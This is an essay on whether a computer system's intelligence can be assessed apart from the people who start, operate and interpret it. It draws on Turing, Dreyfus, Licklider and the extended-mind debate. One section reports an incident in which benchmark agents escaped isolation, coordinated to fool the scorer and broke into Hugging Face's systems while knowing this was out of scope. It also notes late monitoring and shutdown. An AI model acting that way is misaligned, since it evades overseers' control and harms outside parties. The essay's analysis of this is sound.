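# Whether a computer system's intelligence can be assessed apart from the people who run it

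## The question, and what people do for a computer

People build a computer system, start it, give it a task, often correct it as it works, and then read and judge its output. When the output looks intelligent, an assessor has to find out how much of the intelligence belongs to the system and how much to the people. Researchers who compare systems need to know this, and so does an employer considering whether to let one run unattended overnight. Philosophers disagree about whether it even makes sense to separate the two.

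Recent mathematics has made the question pressing. The mathematician Axel Boldt writes in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) that language models became much better at settling open conjectures in late 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI was crediting the proof of a famous conjecture entirely to its model. Proofs are unusually clear cases because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it.

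The system being assessed usually includes a model, a program that its makers have trained on large amounts of data. A language model takes in text and produces text, and the text a person gives it is the prompt. For longer work, a model needs a harness, which is software that supplies tools, memory and further instructions and runs the model step by step. An agent is a model in a harness that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Researchers compare models and agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Engineers say there is a human in the loop when a person must act or approve before the output takes effect, as when a doctor signs off a program's reading of a scan.

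### Switching on, operating, interpreting

Someone who presses the button on a robot vacuum cleaner and leaves the house has only switched it on. She has given it power, a start command and a goal (clean this floor), but she doesn't steer it around the chair legs.

A tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to his landlord. He rejects two drafts, points out that the date is wrong, and sends the third. Some of the judgement in that letter is his, because he was operating the system by prompting it, correcting it and selecting among its outputs.

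After a computer produces its output, people interpret it. A shopper adds up three items on a calculator and the display shows 413. She reads the digits as a price, remembers that nothing in the basket cost more than ten euros, and concludes that she missed the decimal point. She, not the calculator, interpreted the digits as an answer and recognized that it was wrong.

An operator is a person who starts a system, gives it a task or steers it while it works, and an interpreter is a person who decides what the output means and whether it is right. One person often does all of this within a minute, which is partly why people treat the jobs as one.

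In research, too, people's involvement ranges from switching a system on to operating it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture, an important conjecture in algebraic geometry, was false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked a friend for suggesting the problem and the AI model for working on it during the World Cup final, and several independent mathematicians then verified the counterexample. Alpöge seems to have done little more than switch the model on, but he posted the counterexample without explanation, so the post doesn't show what went into the prompt. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) is plainly a case of operating. The language model Claude generated the ideas, the proofs and the verification code, while the author chose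 which problems to attack and when to give one up, ran every computation, enforced a checking protocol and caught a substantial number of the model's errors.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about machines and their users tend to shift between three claims. The inertness claim is that a machine does nothing without people. Ada Lovelace made this claim, and Alan Turing answered it. The joint-system claim is that intelligence belongs to the human-computer system (one or more people and one or more machines, treated as a single unit), and that researchers should therefore study that system. One defence of this claim comes from philosophers who count a notebook as part of its owner's mind. The autonomy claim has two opposed versions, one that people should aim to give general AI autonomy and the other that they should not. General AI here means a system that is capable across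 a wide range of tasks. Autonomy is the extent to which a system works, and chooses what to work on, without human intervention, and researchers sort it into levels.

Whether a computer is inert is a question of fact. Whether to treat the computer and the people who run it as a joint system is a question about what to measure, and whether to make it autonomous is a question about what to build. Examples suggest that answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, and it would be surprising if it did.

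A car engine does not run until somebody turns the key, but engineers bolt engines to a test bench and measure their power with no driver present. Anyone who accepts this practice agrees that an engine is worth measuring apart from its driver, even though it needs a person to start it.

Computers also help people. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should measure how much more people achieve with a machine, instead of pitting machines against people. They accept that machines can also work alone. Self-driving cars, they say, need rigorous testing by themselves, even though they operate among other drivers, fleet monitors and regulators. This is a mild form of the joint-system claim, since they would keep solo benchmarks as a cheap first screen and object only to treating them as the sole measure that matters.

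They oppose making solo performance the target largely for economic reasons, since machines that substitute for workers can displace them and depress wages. But that worry depends on machines being able to do the work with little help, and it would be much weaker if they were useless without constant human steering. So a person can oppose autonomy as a goal while rejecting a strong reading of inertness.

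Someone who wants AI to be autonomous may still agree that every existing machine depends on its users, and regard that dependence as the thing to fix. One entry in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) makes autonomy part of the goal, describing a general AI that would "autonomously acquire" a very wide range of knowledge and skills and improve itself through "self-directed learning". A hospital researcher with no opinion about autonomy may test radiologists and software in pairs simply because the hospital uses them that way.

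Writers do use these claims to support one another. *How AI Fails Us*, a 2022 essay by Siddarth and others that Kulveit and colleagues cite, rejects the vision of autonomous AI on the ground that it "misconstrues the nature of intelligence", which the essay takes to be social and relational. The essay uses a view about where intelligence lies as a reason for what to build. That may be a good reason, but it needs a further premise, because people can want a machine that works alone whether or not they would call it intelligent.

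### Three ways of depending on a person

"The machine needed a human" can describe three quite different situations, and an assessor needs a different test for each.

The person may have supplied an enabling condition, such as electric power or a start command, which the system needs in order to run but which does none of the task's intellectual work. One can test for this by replacing the person with something that knows nothing about the task, such as a timer, and seeing whether the result stays the same. A timer could replace the person who starts the vacuum cleaner, but not the person who sends the tenant's letter back for a third draft. The test is harder to apply to language models because the start command usually arrives with a description of the task, which can contain hints.

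A contribution is an input that does part of the intellectual work, such as a hint, a correction or the choice of the best of many outputs. An assessor can test for contributions by removing them and seeing what the system can still do. One example is First Proof, a project that set language models research-level questions whose answers experts had found but not yet published. OpenAI described its attempts at the first batch, in February 2026, as having "limited human supervision". People suggested that the models retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier, and asked them to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented. For the second batch, in June, Boldt reports a guarantee that the models worked with no human help at all. Four systems tried ten problems, and seven of the problems received at least one acceptable solution. This establishes that models could answer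 some research questions of this kind without human guidance, though the figure of seven combines the results of all four systems. Because the questions differed between the batches, comparing the two rounds doesn't show how much the February help mattered.

A larger trial points the same way. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents search for proofs in parallel and another agent verifies them. The researchers first used it by hand on problems that experts had selected, and got eight results. They then ran it on about 3,800 open problems extracted from papers, without human guidance specific to any problem, and report solving about 200, or roughly one in nineteen. The low rate is not an objection here, because the question is whether the system can solve any problems without that guidance. People were still involved, however, since mathematicians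 had posed the problems, and four answers to questions from papers at a leading theory conference were confirmed by the papers' authors.

The remaining kind of dependence is on a person for evidence that the output is good. A correct proof is correct even if nobody reads it, but removing the judge changes how much anyone is entitled to believe about it. The test is therefore to change the source of the evidence. Several independent experts assessed second-batch First Proof solutions under blinded conditions. A proof can also be translated into Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), from a Peking University group, reports that the group's system resolved an open problem in commutative algebra and verified the proof in Lean "with essentially no human involvement". Boldt favours such checks but warns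 that language models have exploited bugs in proof checkers and that the formal statement may not match the theorem people had in mind. A person should therefore still read the statement to check that it matches.

People who interpret a computer's output can also make mistakes. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had located solutions that already existed in the literature. Finding ten forgotten answers is useful, but people mistook the literature search for original solutions.

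### Two working definitions of intelligence

How much these human roles matter depends partly on what the assessor means by intelligence. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* separates a dictionary definition, which summarises how people use a word, from a working definition, which a researcher adopts to set a goal. Assessors who use different working definitions can reach different conclusions about the human roles.

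Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Since a tester cannot assume that a machine understands instructions, they propose to guide it with rewards, as an animal trainer does with food. They concede that this makes it hard to distinguish working out what the task is from solving it. They also see an advantage in testing machines rather than humans. The tester's role can be automated, which reduces the expense and bias that a human tester introduces.

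A measure like this takes little account of people. A numerical reward replaces the person who would interpret what the system does. Somebody chose the environments and decided what would earn a reward, but they did so before the measurement began, and the score doesn't reflect that work. It also doesn't show how people operated the system. If someone gave the system a hint, or ran it fifty times and entered the best attempt, the only difference would be a higher score.

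Wang instead defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) requires that the system be finite, with too little storage and time, that it work in real time, and that it be open, which means that its developers have not specified the content of its tasks in advance. The system adapts by using past experience to predict what will come and by dividing its limited resources among unlimited demands. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that this definition does not require success, since a system can make the fullest use of what it has and still fail.

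Wang's definition leaves out the interpreter who marks answers right or wrong, but it does constrain the developers, who may not build the answers in beforehand. On a performance test, a user's correction is outside help, and an assessor should subtract it. For Wang, a correction looks more like experience, and the assessor should judge what the system makes of it. Suppose one tax program answers every question from tables its makers filled in, and another starts badly but improves each time an accountant corrects it. A benchmark of tax questions would favour the first program, but Wang would favour the second. In their reply to him, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin suggest that task success should play a slightly larger part, which they think is closer to the way people speak of animals and human experts.

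Neither definition gives any weight to who pressed the start button.

### One proof and the people around it

A single result can involve all of these roles. The cycle double cover conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines. A cycle is a loop along the lines, and a bridge is a line whose removal would disconnect part of the network. The conjecture is that every network without bridges has a collection of cycles that uses each line exactly twice. In a triangular pyramid, for example, the outlines of the four faces use each edge twice, because each edge borders two faces. In July 2026 OpenAI published a general proof about two pages long.

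People had posed the problem long before. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* names Tutte, Itai and Rodeh, Szekeres, and Seymour. Press reports called the problem fifty years old, but Tutte recalled in a 1987 letter that it had circulated in conversation well before anyone published it. Zhang (2026) reproduces the letter in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*.

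Staff at OpenAI started the run with a prompt of nearly two pages. In OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, they told the model to assume that a proof existed, to use up to 64 agents at once, to withhold the favoured approach from most of them, and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. The model finished in just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

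People can reasonably disagree about whether that prompt contributed to the proof or only enabled the model to produce it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, calls most of it scaffolding to get the model to put in the effort. Boldt sees in it the work of experts who knew the conjecture's pitfalls. Each is right about different lines of the prompt. The demand for eight hours' work contains no mathematics, but the list of errors that typically spoil such proofs does. The instruction to assume that a proof exists falls somewhere between the two. It meant the model didn't have to search for a counterexample, but nobody then knew the conjecture to be true, so the staff were guessing. Rerunning the model without the list of errors would be one way to find out how much the list helped.

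The proof went through two rounds of selection. During the run, agents attacked one another's candidate proofs, and the model returned one that survived. OpenAI then decided what to announce. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder, says companies are trying many open problems at once and reporting only the successes. The published proof and prompt do not include the number of failed runs.

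A wider group of people checked the proof. Johannes Carmesin, in *The cycle double cover theorem*, states flatly that it is correct, and lists separate write-ups by Jim Geelen and Sang-il Oum and several independent formalisations in Lean, one of them partly his own. Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, rearranged the argument so that advanced undergraduates could follow it, and disclosed that GPT 5.6 did parts of the revision under his guidance.

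## Whether a machine that must be switched on can be intelligent

OpenAI's staff had to start the run that produced the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, and every computer that has ever run has had a person somewhere in its history. Some people infer that whatever intelligence the results show must belong to the people. This is the inertness argument. Spelled out, it has four premises:

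1. A computer does nothing until a person starts it.
2. Once started, it does only what people have told it to do.
3. A computer needs nothing, so nothing matters to it, and people have to supply its goals and decide what is relevant to them.
4. Something that gets its start, its instructions and its goals from people is not itself intelligent.

The premise that a computer needs a person to start it is true, or nearly so. A timer or another program can start it, but somebody set the timer. People also depend on things outside themselves, however. A surgeon can't operate without food and sleep, her parents and teachers raised and trained her, and her patients come from a referral list. Her need for food and referrals doesn't count against her skill, because they are only enabling conditions, like a start command.

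A surgeon with no referrals still does other things with her day, whereas a language model with no prompt computes nothing. Alan Turing discussed a version of this worry in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that a person can put an idea into a machine, and the machine will respond and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared this with a pile of nuclear fuel. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance grows. Turing thought most human minds were also below the critical size, since an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. On this view, both people and machines need input, and what matters is how much they produce in response.

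### Doing only what people order

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished building. She said it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She still thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could work on.

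Her remark can mean that a machine produces nothing its makers didn't already know how to produce, or that it starts nothing they didn't ask for. Different evidence bears on each claim.

Turing replied that machines often surprised him, though he admitted this was largely because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. He didn't think this weakened his case, since people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a set of facts immediately sees everything that follows from them. He also expected critics to say that his surprise was a creative act of his own, for which the machine deserved no credit. He answered that being surprised by another person or a book requires the same creative act.

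Surprise alone is weak evidence, since the weather and broken calculators also surprise people. A surprising result counts for more if it is also correct, and machines have now produced such results in mathematics. Nobody could have ordered a machine to prove the cycle double cover conjecture step by step, because nobody knew the steps. If Lovelace meant that a machine can't go beyond what its makers know how to do, she was right about the Analytical Engine, but the claim is false of current models. Turing thought that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect more.

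His other reply was that a machine can learn. He proposed building a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside it. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work was not simply the growth of a seed planted by teaching. The way language models are now trained partly fits this proposal, since developers use examples and rewards instead of writing out the rules the model will follow.

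AI researchers have disagreed about how much learning changes a machine. In 2011 Alexander Kruel began interviewing AI researchers about the risks of AI. Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation, told him that an adaptive system's design never fully determines its behaviour, because its experience also shapes it. Pat Hayes, by contrast, said that a machine that has learnt something is the same thing as before, better informed but not more intelligent. He said the same about people, so his view gives no reason to treat a taught machine differently from a taught child.

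Turing does not explain in either reply where a machine's goals come from. The machine's teacher decides what earns a reward, whereas a child in a classroom may also want things that no teacher taught them to want, such as going outside.

### A machine that needs nothing

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built the best modern version of the argument on this gap. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that a person's situation depends on human needs. Someone who walks into a kitchen thirsty notices the tap and the glasses without first going through a list of facts about the room and marking some as relevant. A computer, as Dreyfus saw it, starts with neutral facts, any of which might matter, and a person has to assign them values in advance. Adding rules about relevance won't help, because the computer will then need rules about when to apply those rules.

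Dreyfus added that people often don't know what they need until they find it. A man doesn't need a particular woman until he falls in love with her, and then nobody else will do. A programmer has to state a machine's objective beforehand, so Dreyfus thought the machine couldn't discover its goals this way. The philosopher John Haugeland later said that computers don't give a damn, which is a blunter version of the general complaint.

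This is a better argument than Lovelace's because surprising results don't refute it. A model may prove a conjecture that no mathematician could, but mathematicians had already decided it was worth proving.

One response is that intelligence and motivation are separable. William Uther, another of the researchers Kruel interviewed, pointed out that a human helper is intelligent but also has goals of her own, so somebody has to spend time persuading her. With an AI, he said, all the intelligence would work towards the user's goals without argument. He described most of his colleagues as working on artificial intelligence, not "artificial self-motivation".

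Hayes described something similar when Kruel asked him about the dangers of superintelligence. He imagined an unworldly boffin with no intentions or desires that just thinks about the questions people ask it, much like later proposals for AI without goals of its own. Hayes was explaining why he saw no danger in such a machine, and he didn't discuss whether a machine needs people to be intelligent. But if his boffin is possible, it is a counterexample to the inertness argument, because it is superintelligent and would never start anything, though imagining such a machine doesn't show that anyone could build it.

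Dreyfus would deny that a machine without needs could solve open-ended problems. If needs determine what is relevant, and if solving such problems is mostly a matter of finding what is relevant, then the machine will fail. Whether he is right depends largely on whether a machine can identify what is relevant to a task without caring about anything.

On this point, the evidence has moved against Dreyfus since 1972. A language model asked to write to a landlord about a broken boiler will mention the cold bedroom and leave out the colour of the wallpaper, though nobody gave it a rule about wallpaper. The Bolzano system had to find for itself which known results were relevant to each open problem it solved. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that the models learnt relevance from text written by people with needs, so the ability still depends indirectly on human needs. That is probably right about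 where the ability came from, but it doesn't show that the models lack it. A doctor who has never been seriously ill still knows which symptoms matter, because she learnt this from patients and teachers.

People and machines do differ in where their goals come from, though the difference is easy to overstate. Nobody chooses to get hungry, and most employees spend the day on tasks a manager assigned, so human goals also come from outside if "outside" includes evolution and upbringing. But an employee with no assignment still wants things, may turn down an assignment that conflicts with something else she cares about, and has something to lose if her plans fail. None of this is clearly true of a model waiting for a prompt.

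A system can be intelligent even if people chose its ultimate goals. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't count this against the system, because it measures success at whatever the environment rewards. Someone who thinks the best use of intelligence is working out what is worth doing will see a serious gap, but it is a gap in one ability. An assessor can report that people chose the goals, give the system no credit for choosing them, and still give it credit for a proof it produces. Concluding that a system has no intelligence because its goals come from outside is much too strong, since the same reasoning would deny intelligence to many employees who work toward goals set by others.

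### Whom people call the cause

According to the inertness argument, the person who starts a machine is the real source of what it does. People's ordinary judgements of cause are more complicated. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants short fictional stories in which a user and an AI system both contributed to hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses. They also rated how much each was to blame, how far each could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without each.

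In the main experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. The average ratings of cause were as follows:

| Version of the story | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

When the user asked only for money, participants rated the AI as much more of a cause than the person who had started it. Carro and Lagnado found that the ratings changed only slightly, and not significantly, when the AI also came up with the goal. These participants seem to have cared more about who chose the means than about who supplied the goal, although the inertness argument puts great weight on the goal's source.

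The two cases also differ in whether the user has done wrong, since ordering a theft is wrong and asking for money is not. People tend to pick out wrongdoers as causes, so some of the shift may reflect the user's innocence rather than the AI's independence.

Another experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Participants rated the person as more of a cause, by roughly 83 to 57, even when the AI had specified the crime. So the person got the higher rating whether giving the orders or following them. The researchers suggest that this is because people can depart from instructions, and participants may see an AI as less free to do so. If so, the participants' intuition is close to the inertness claim.

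The researchers also described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. This lowered the user's average rating from 51 to 25, even though he still asked only for money. Adding a careless developer to the story also lowered the user's rating but left the AI's largely unchanged.

Ratings that halve when the experimenter redescribes the machine can't be measuring how much the user contributed. They do help predict how a jury or a newspaper reader will react to a story about AI, at least one about a crime.

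### The Hugging Face incident

Lovelace's remark could also mean that a machine starts nothing its makers didn't ask for. The best evidence on this comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and use weaknesses in software. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

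OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts. They published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

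The two accounts show that people had supplied a great deal:

- the tasks, with an instruction to use only one specified weakness in each and a warning that any other approach would fail;
- the models' training, which included practice in working with other agents;
- the test conditions, with some safeguards deliberately off, tens of thousands of agents running at once, and budgets that let some of them run for days;
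- by mistake, many tasks that no agent could complete in the permitted way, an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the total.

The agents began the following without any person asking:

- They contacted one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.
- They divided up the work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts to others.
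- They looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer, so that even impossible tasks would earn a pass.
- Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information.
- About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently in the main to learn how the scorer worked.

This is hard to reconcile with the premise that a machine does only what people have told it to do. People had told these agents to take one route, and the agents put enormous effort into others. In one case, an agent reasoned that its instructions didn't cover outside systems and paused. Another agent, not a person, then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI presents this as an example of how agents could draw one another into behaviour that nobody intended.

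The transcripts suggest that the agents were more aware of what they were doing than early coverage implied. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, partly because they expected the research on cheating to be useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Fortune (2026) had made them sound more like a tool, reporting in July that the models were just completing a task and may not even have considered their actions to be cheating.

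People still influenced what the agents did unasked. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training the models to work together. It also found that one training run had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to cheat in the tests. The outside investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. On the available evidence, people had helped to form the agents' habits but had no part in the plan, which is roughly a parent's relation to what a grown child does.

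The incident is weaker evidence about ultimate goals. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluations, and most of what they did can be traced to the aim of passing a test that people had set. But the agents chose the intermediate goals, including some that nobody would have predicted from the task. The agents that sacrificed their own chances to benefit others are harder to explain this way. Nobody had assigned them that goal, although their training in joint work may account for it.

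A follower of Dreyfus might reply that the agents showed very poor judgement about what mattered. Most already had the correct answer to their task but kept working, in many cases for days, because they had read a paper on the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and OpenAI says the extra work did not improve their scores. A person who cared about the purpose of the test would probably have reported that the task was impossible and stopped. This objection is fair, but it concerns what the agents were trying to do more than how well they could reason. They had found a paper that seemed to explain how they would be scored and drawn a sensible but wrong conclusion from it.

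The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the impression that the agents were well organised. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They warn that its summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They also had no access to the model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even if the agents were much less impressive than the summaries suggest, they would still have started projects that no person had requested.

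### The off switch

An off switch doesn't rule out intelligence, though some people feel that it does. An anaesthetist can stop a chess champion from thinking, and nobody concludes that the champion couldn't play. Being hard to stop doesn't make something intelligent either, as a forest fire shows. Turing saw no conflict between intelligence and an off switch. In a 1951 radio talk, he considered machines that might think more intelligently than people, and supposed that people might keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

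Uther told Kruel that it isn't hard to build in an off switch, and that in most cases this would be a very simple solution to the film scenario of machines running amok. But someone also has to know when to use the switch, as the Hugging Face incident shows. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's monitoring picked up unusual activity, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI began to shut down the runs on 19 July. The company could have stopped the runs at any point, but the people in a position to do so didn't yet understand what the agents were doing.

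## Choosing which parts count as the system

The system boundary is the assessor's decision about which parts belong to the thing being assessed and which belong to its surroundings. It determines what can be credited or blamed for a result. OpenAI's staff, for example, could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Someone studying the agents would treat those staff as part of the surroundings, while someone investigating the company would treat them as a part that failed. The two wouldn't contradict each other, because they would be assessing different things.

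### From the model outwards

Suppose a law firm wants to know how well software finds unusual clauses in contracts. The narrowest boundary includes only the model. The firm gives several models the same contracts and instructions, then compares the lists they return. Even here, somebody has to write the instructions and other software has to pass the text in and out, so the firm learns only which model finds more clauses in this setup, not which would do best with better instructions or a search tool.

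Now the firm adds a harness that lets the model search old contracts and recheck its own list, and the share of clauses found rises from 60 to 80 per cent. The firm can say that the product finds 80 per cent of the clauses in contracts like these, but not that the model has improved, because the model hasn't changed.

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers researchers a standard card for documenting an evaluation, and the first entry records whether they are testing the model or the system. A model test might check how accurate the generated text is, while a system test includes the interface and interactions that designers have built around the model. One sample card describes AngleKindling, a tool that suggests story angles to journalists. Twelve professional journalists tried it and a rival tool in sessions of up to an hour. The researchers counted the angles worth pursuing and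 asked how mentally demanding the work was. They could have scored the suggested angles without involving journalists, but they wouldn't have learned whether the tool was tiring to use.

Ma and colleagues call such a product a "human-AI system", which is a little misleading because their definition leaves out the user. They define it as a model, a user interface and the logic that turns the user's entries into input for the model. The journalists helped to evaluate the system but weren't part of it.

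A wider boundary includes the operator. In the law firm, this is the lawyer who rewords the request, discards false alarms and notices a clause that the software missed. If she and the product together find 95 per cent of the clauses, that figure measures their joint performance, and a less experienced lawyer might get a different result with the same software.

The widest boundary considered here is the organisation. Somebody at the firm decides which contracts go to the software, a second lawyer signs off the result, and a partner decides what to do when they disagree. The firm might have an excellent record with a mediocre model because it sends the model only routine leases. A client cares about the firm's record, but a rival firm considering buying the same software should care much more about the product.

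### The case for including the person

Some writers see the wider boundaries as more than a convenience. They believe much of the thinking happens in the combination of person and equipment, so an assessor who looks at either alone will miss it.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave an early version of this view in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which took its title from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which can't live without each other. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, though he admitted that one subject was an inadequate sample. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results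 while machines did the routine work in between.

Licklider expected the human's and the computer's contributions to blend so completely in many operations that nobody could separate them neatly. In his example, a man and a computer both recall relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests the course of action the man already favoured. If an assessor removes either one to test its contribution, the other still arrives at the same course of action. Either test alone would therefore make the removed party seem to have contributed nothing. The assessor has to run both tests and compare them to see that either party was enough.

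Licklider also thought people's contributions would be partly separable in other operations, and he listed what people and machines would each do. He was willing to concede that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he proposed symbiosis as the best arrangement until then. He said this interim might last ten years or 500.

Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart drew a wider boundary in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He wanted to improve a unit made up of a person and the language, artefacts and methods in which that person is trained. In his example, a person can plan a short memo mentally and needs equipment only to type and distribute it, but planning a long one also takes pencil and paper. The writer also has to decide which of these steps to take and when. Engelbart then imagined a writing machine that could quickly copy passages from old drafts.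 Besides saving typing, it would change how people write, because they could start with a jumble of thoughts and easily rearrange them afterwards. A test of the machine's copying speed would miss that change.

Engelbart looked for the source of intelligence in a computer doing a complex job. He went down from the program's statements to machine commands, circuits and transistors, and didn't find the intelligence at any level. He concluded that it was spread through the organisation of the whole. That seems right, but an assessor can't tell from it where the whole ends. A similar search through a surgeon's brain would find no intelligent cell, yet people still count the surgeon as an intelligent being separate from the nurse beside her.

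*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, describes how a team he watched on a US Navy ship found its position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and read off their bearings. Others passed the bearings along by telephone and wrote them down, and a plotter drew each as a line on the chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. A sailor who took one bearing couldn't work out the position from it, so the crew and its instruments computed something that he did not. An assessor who tested each sailor separately would learn how accurately he read a bearing, but not how often the team caught a misheard number.

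Hutchins's example of the crew is a good reason to study teams, but not as good a reason to study only teams. The accuracy of each bearing is also worth knowing, because a captain with bad fixes would want to know whether the sighting or the plotting was at fault.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and argued that equipment can be part of a person's mind. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it replaces some of the mental rotation they would otherwise do.

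The parity principle, proposed in "The Extended Mind", holds that when part of the world does something people would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking.

In their best-known example, two people go to a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They don't extend this to everything a person might consult, because the claim depends on how Otto uses the notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and accepts it automatically. He also consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down,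 although they are less sure that this is necessary.

Gertler separates the argument's claim that some processing happens outside the brain from its more contentious claim that some beliefs are outside it too. Someone could accept that pressing the Tetris button is part of the player's thinking and still deny that Otto's belief is in his notebook.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made the main objection, which is that Clark and Chalmers confuse being coupled to a process with being part of it. A diver's breathing depends on her air tank at every moment, and adjusting the valve changes how she breathes, but the tank does not breathe. Adams and Aizawa joked that, on the extended view, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also proposed judging whether something is cognitive by whether it has meaning in its own right. Thoughts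 do, but the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people have agreed on how to read English.

Clark replied that nobody thinks the pencil has thoughts, just as nobody thinks a single brain cell does. His claim is about the whole system that includes the pencil. He also challenged the test about meaning by imagining a Martian whose biological memory stores exact images of pages of text. Most people would count those images as part of the Martian's memory, although the words in them depend on convention for their meaning as much as the words in Otto's notebook do.

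Critics can also use the parity principle to argue for the opposite conclusion. Someone who is sure that looking up an address isn't remembering can say that it wouldn't be remembering inside a Martian's head either. The conclusion a person draws from the principle then depends on what they already believed about the mind. O'Regan, in a doctoral thesis on the debate, concludes that the dispute over meaning cannot settle whether the notebook is part of the mind or merely enables it, and that neither side has a decisive argument left.

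Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling alone isn't enough, but Clark and Chalmers ask for more than coupling. An assessor doesn't have to settle the dispute, because both sides expect Otto to do worse when someone takes the notebook away. Clark and Chalmers compare this with removing part of his brain, and neurologists learn much about parts of the brain from patients who have lost them. Clark and Chalmers also accept that the brain, as the set of abilities a person always carries around, is a proper and distinct object of study. So even if they are right about Otto, that doesn't mean researchers can study him only together with the notebook.

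### A person with a model, and a model with a person

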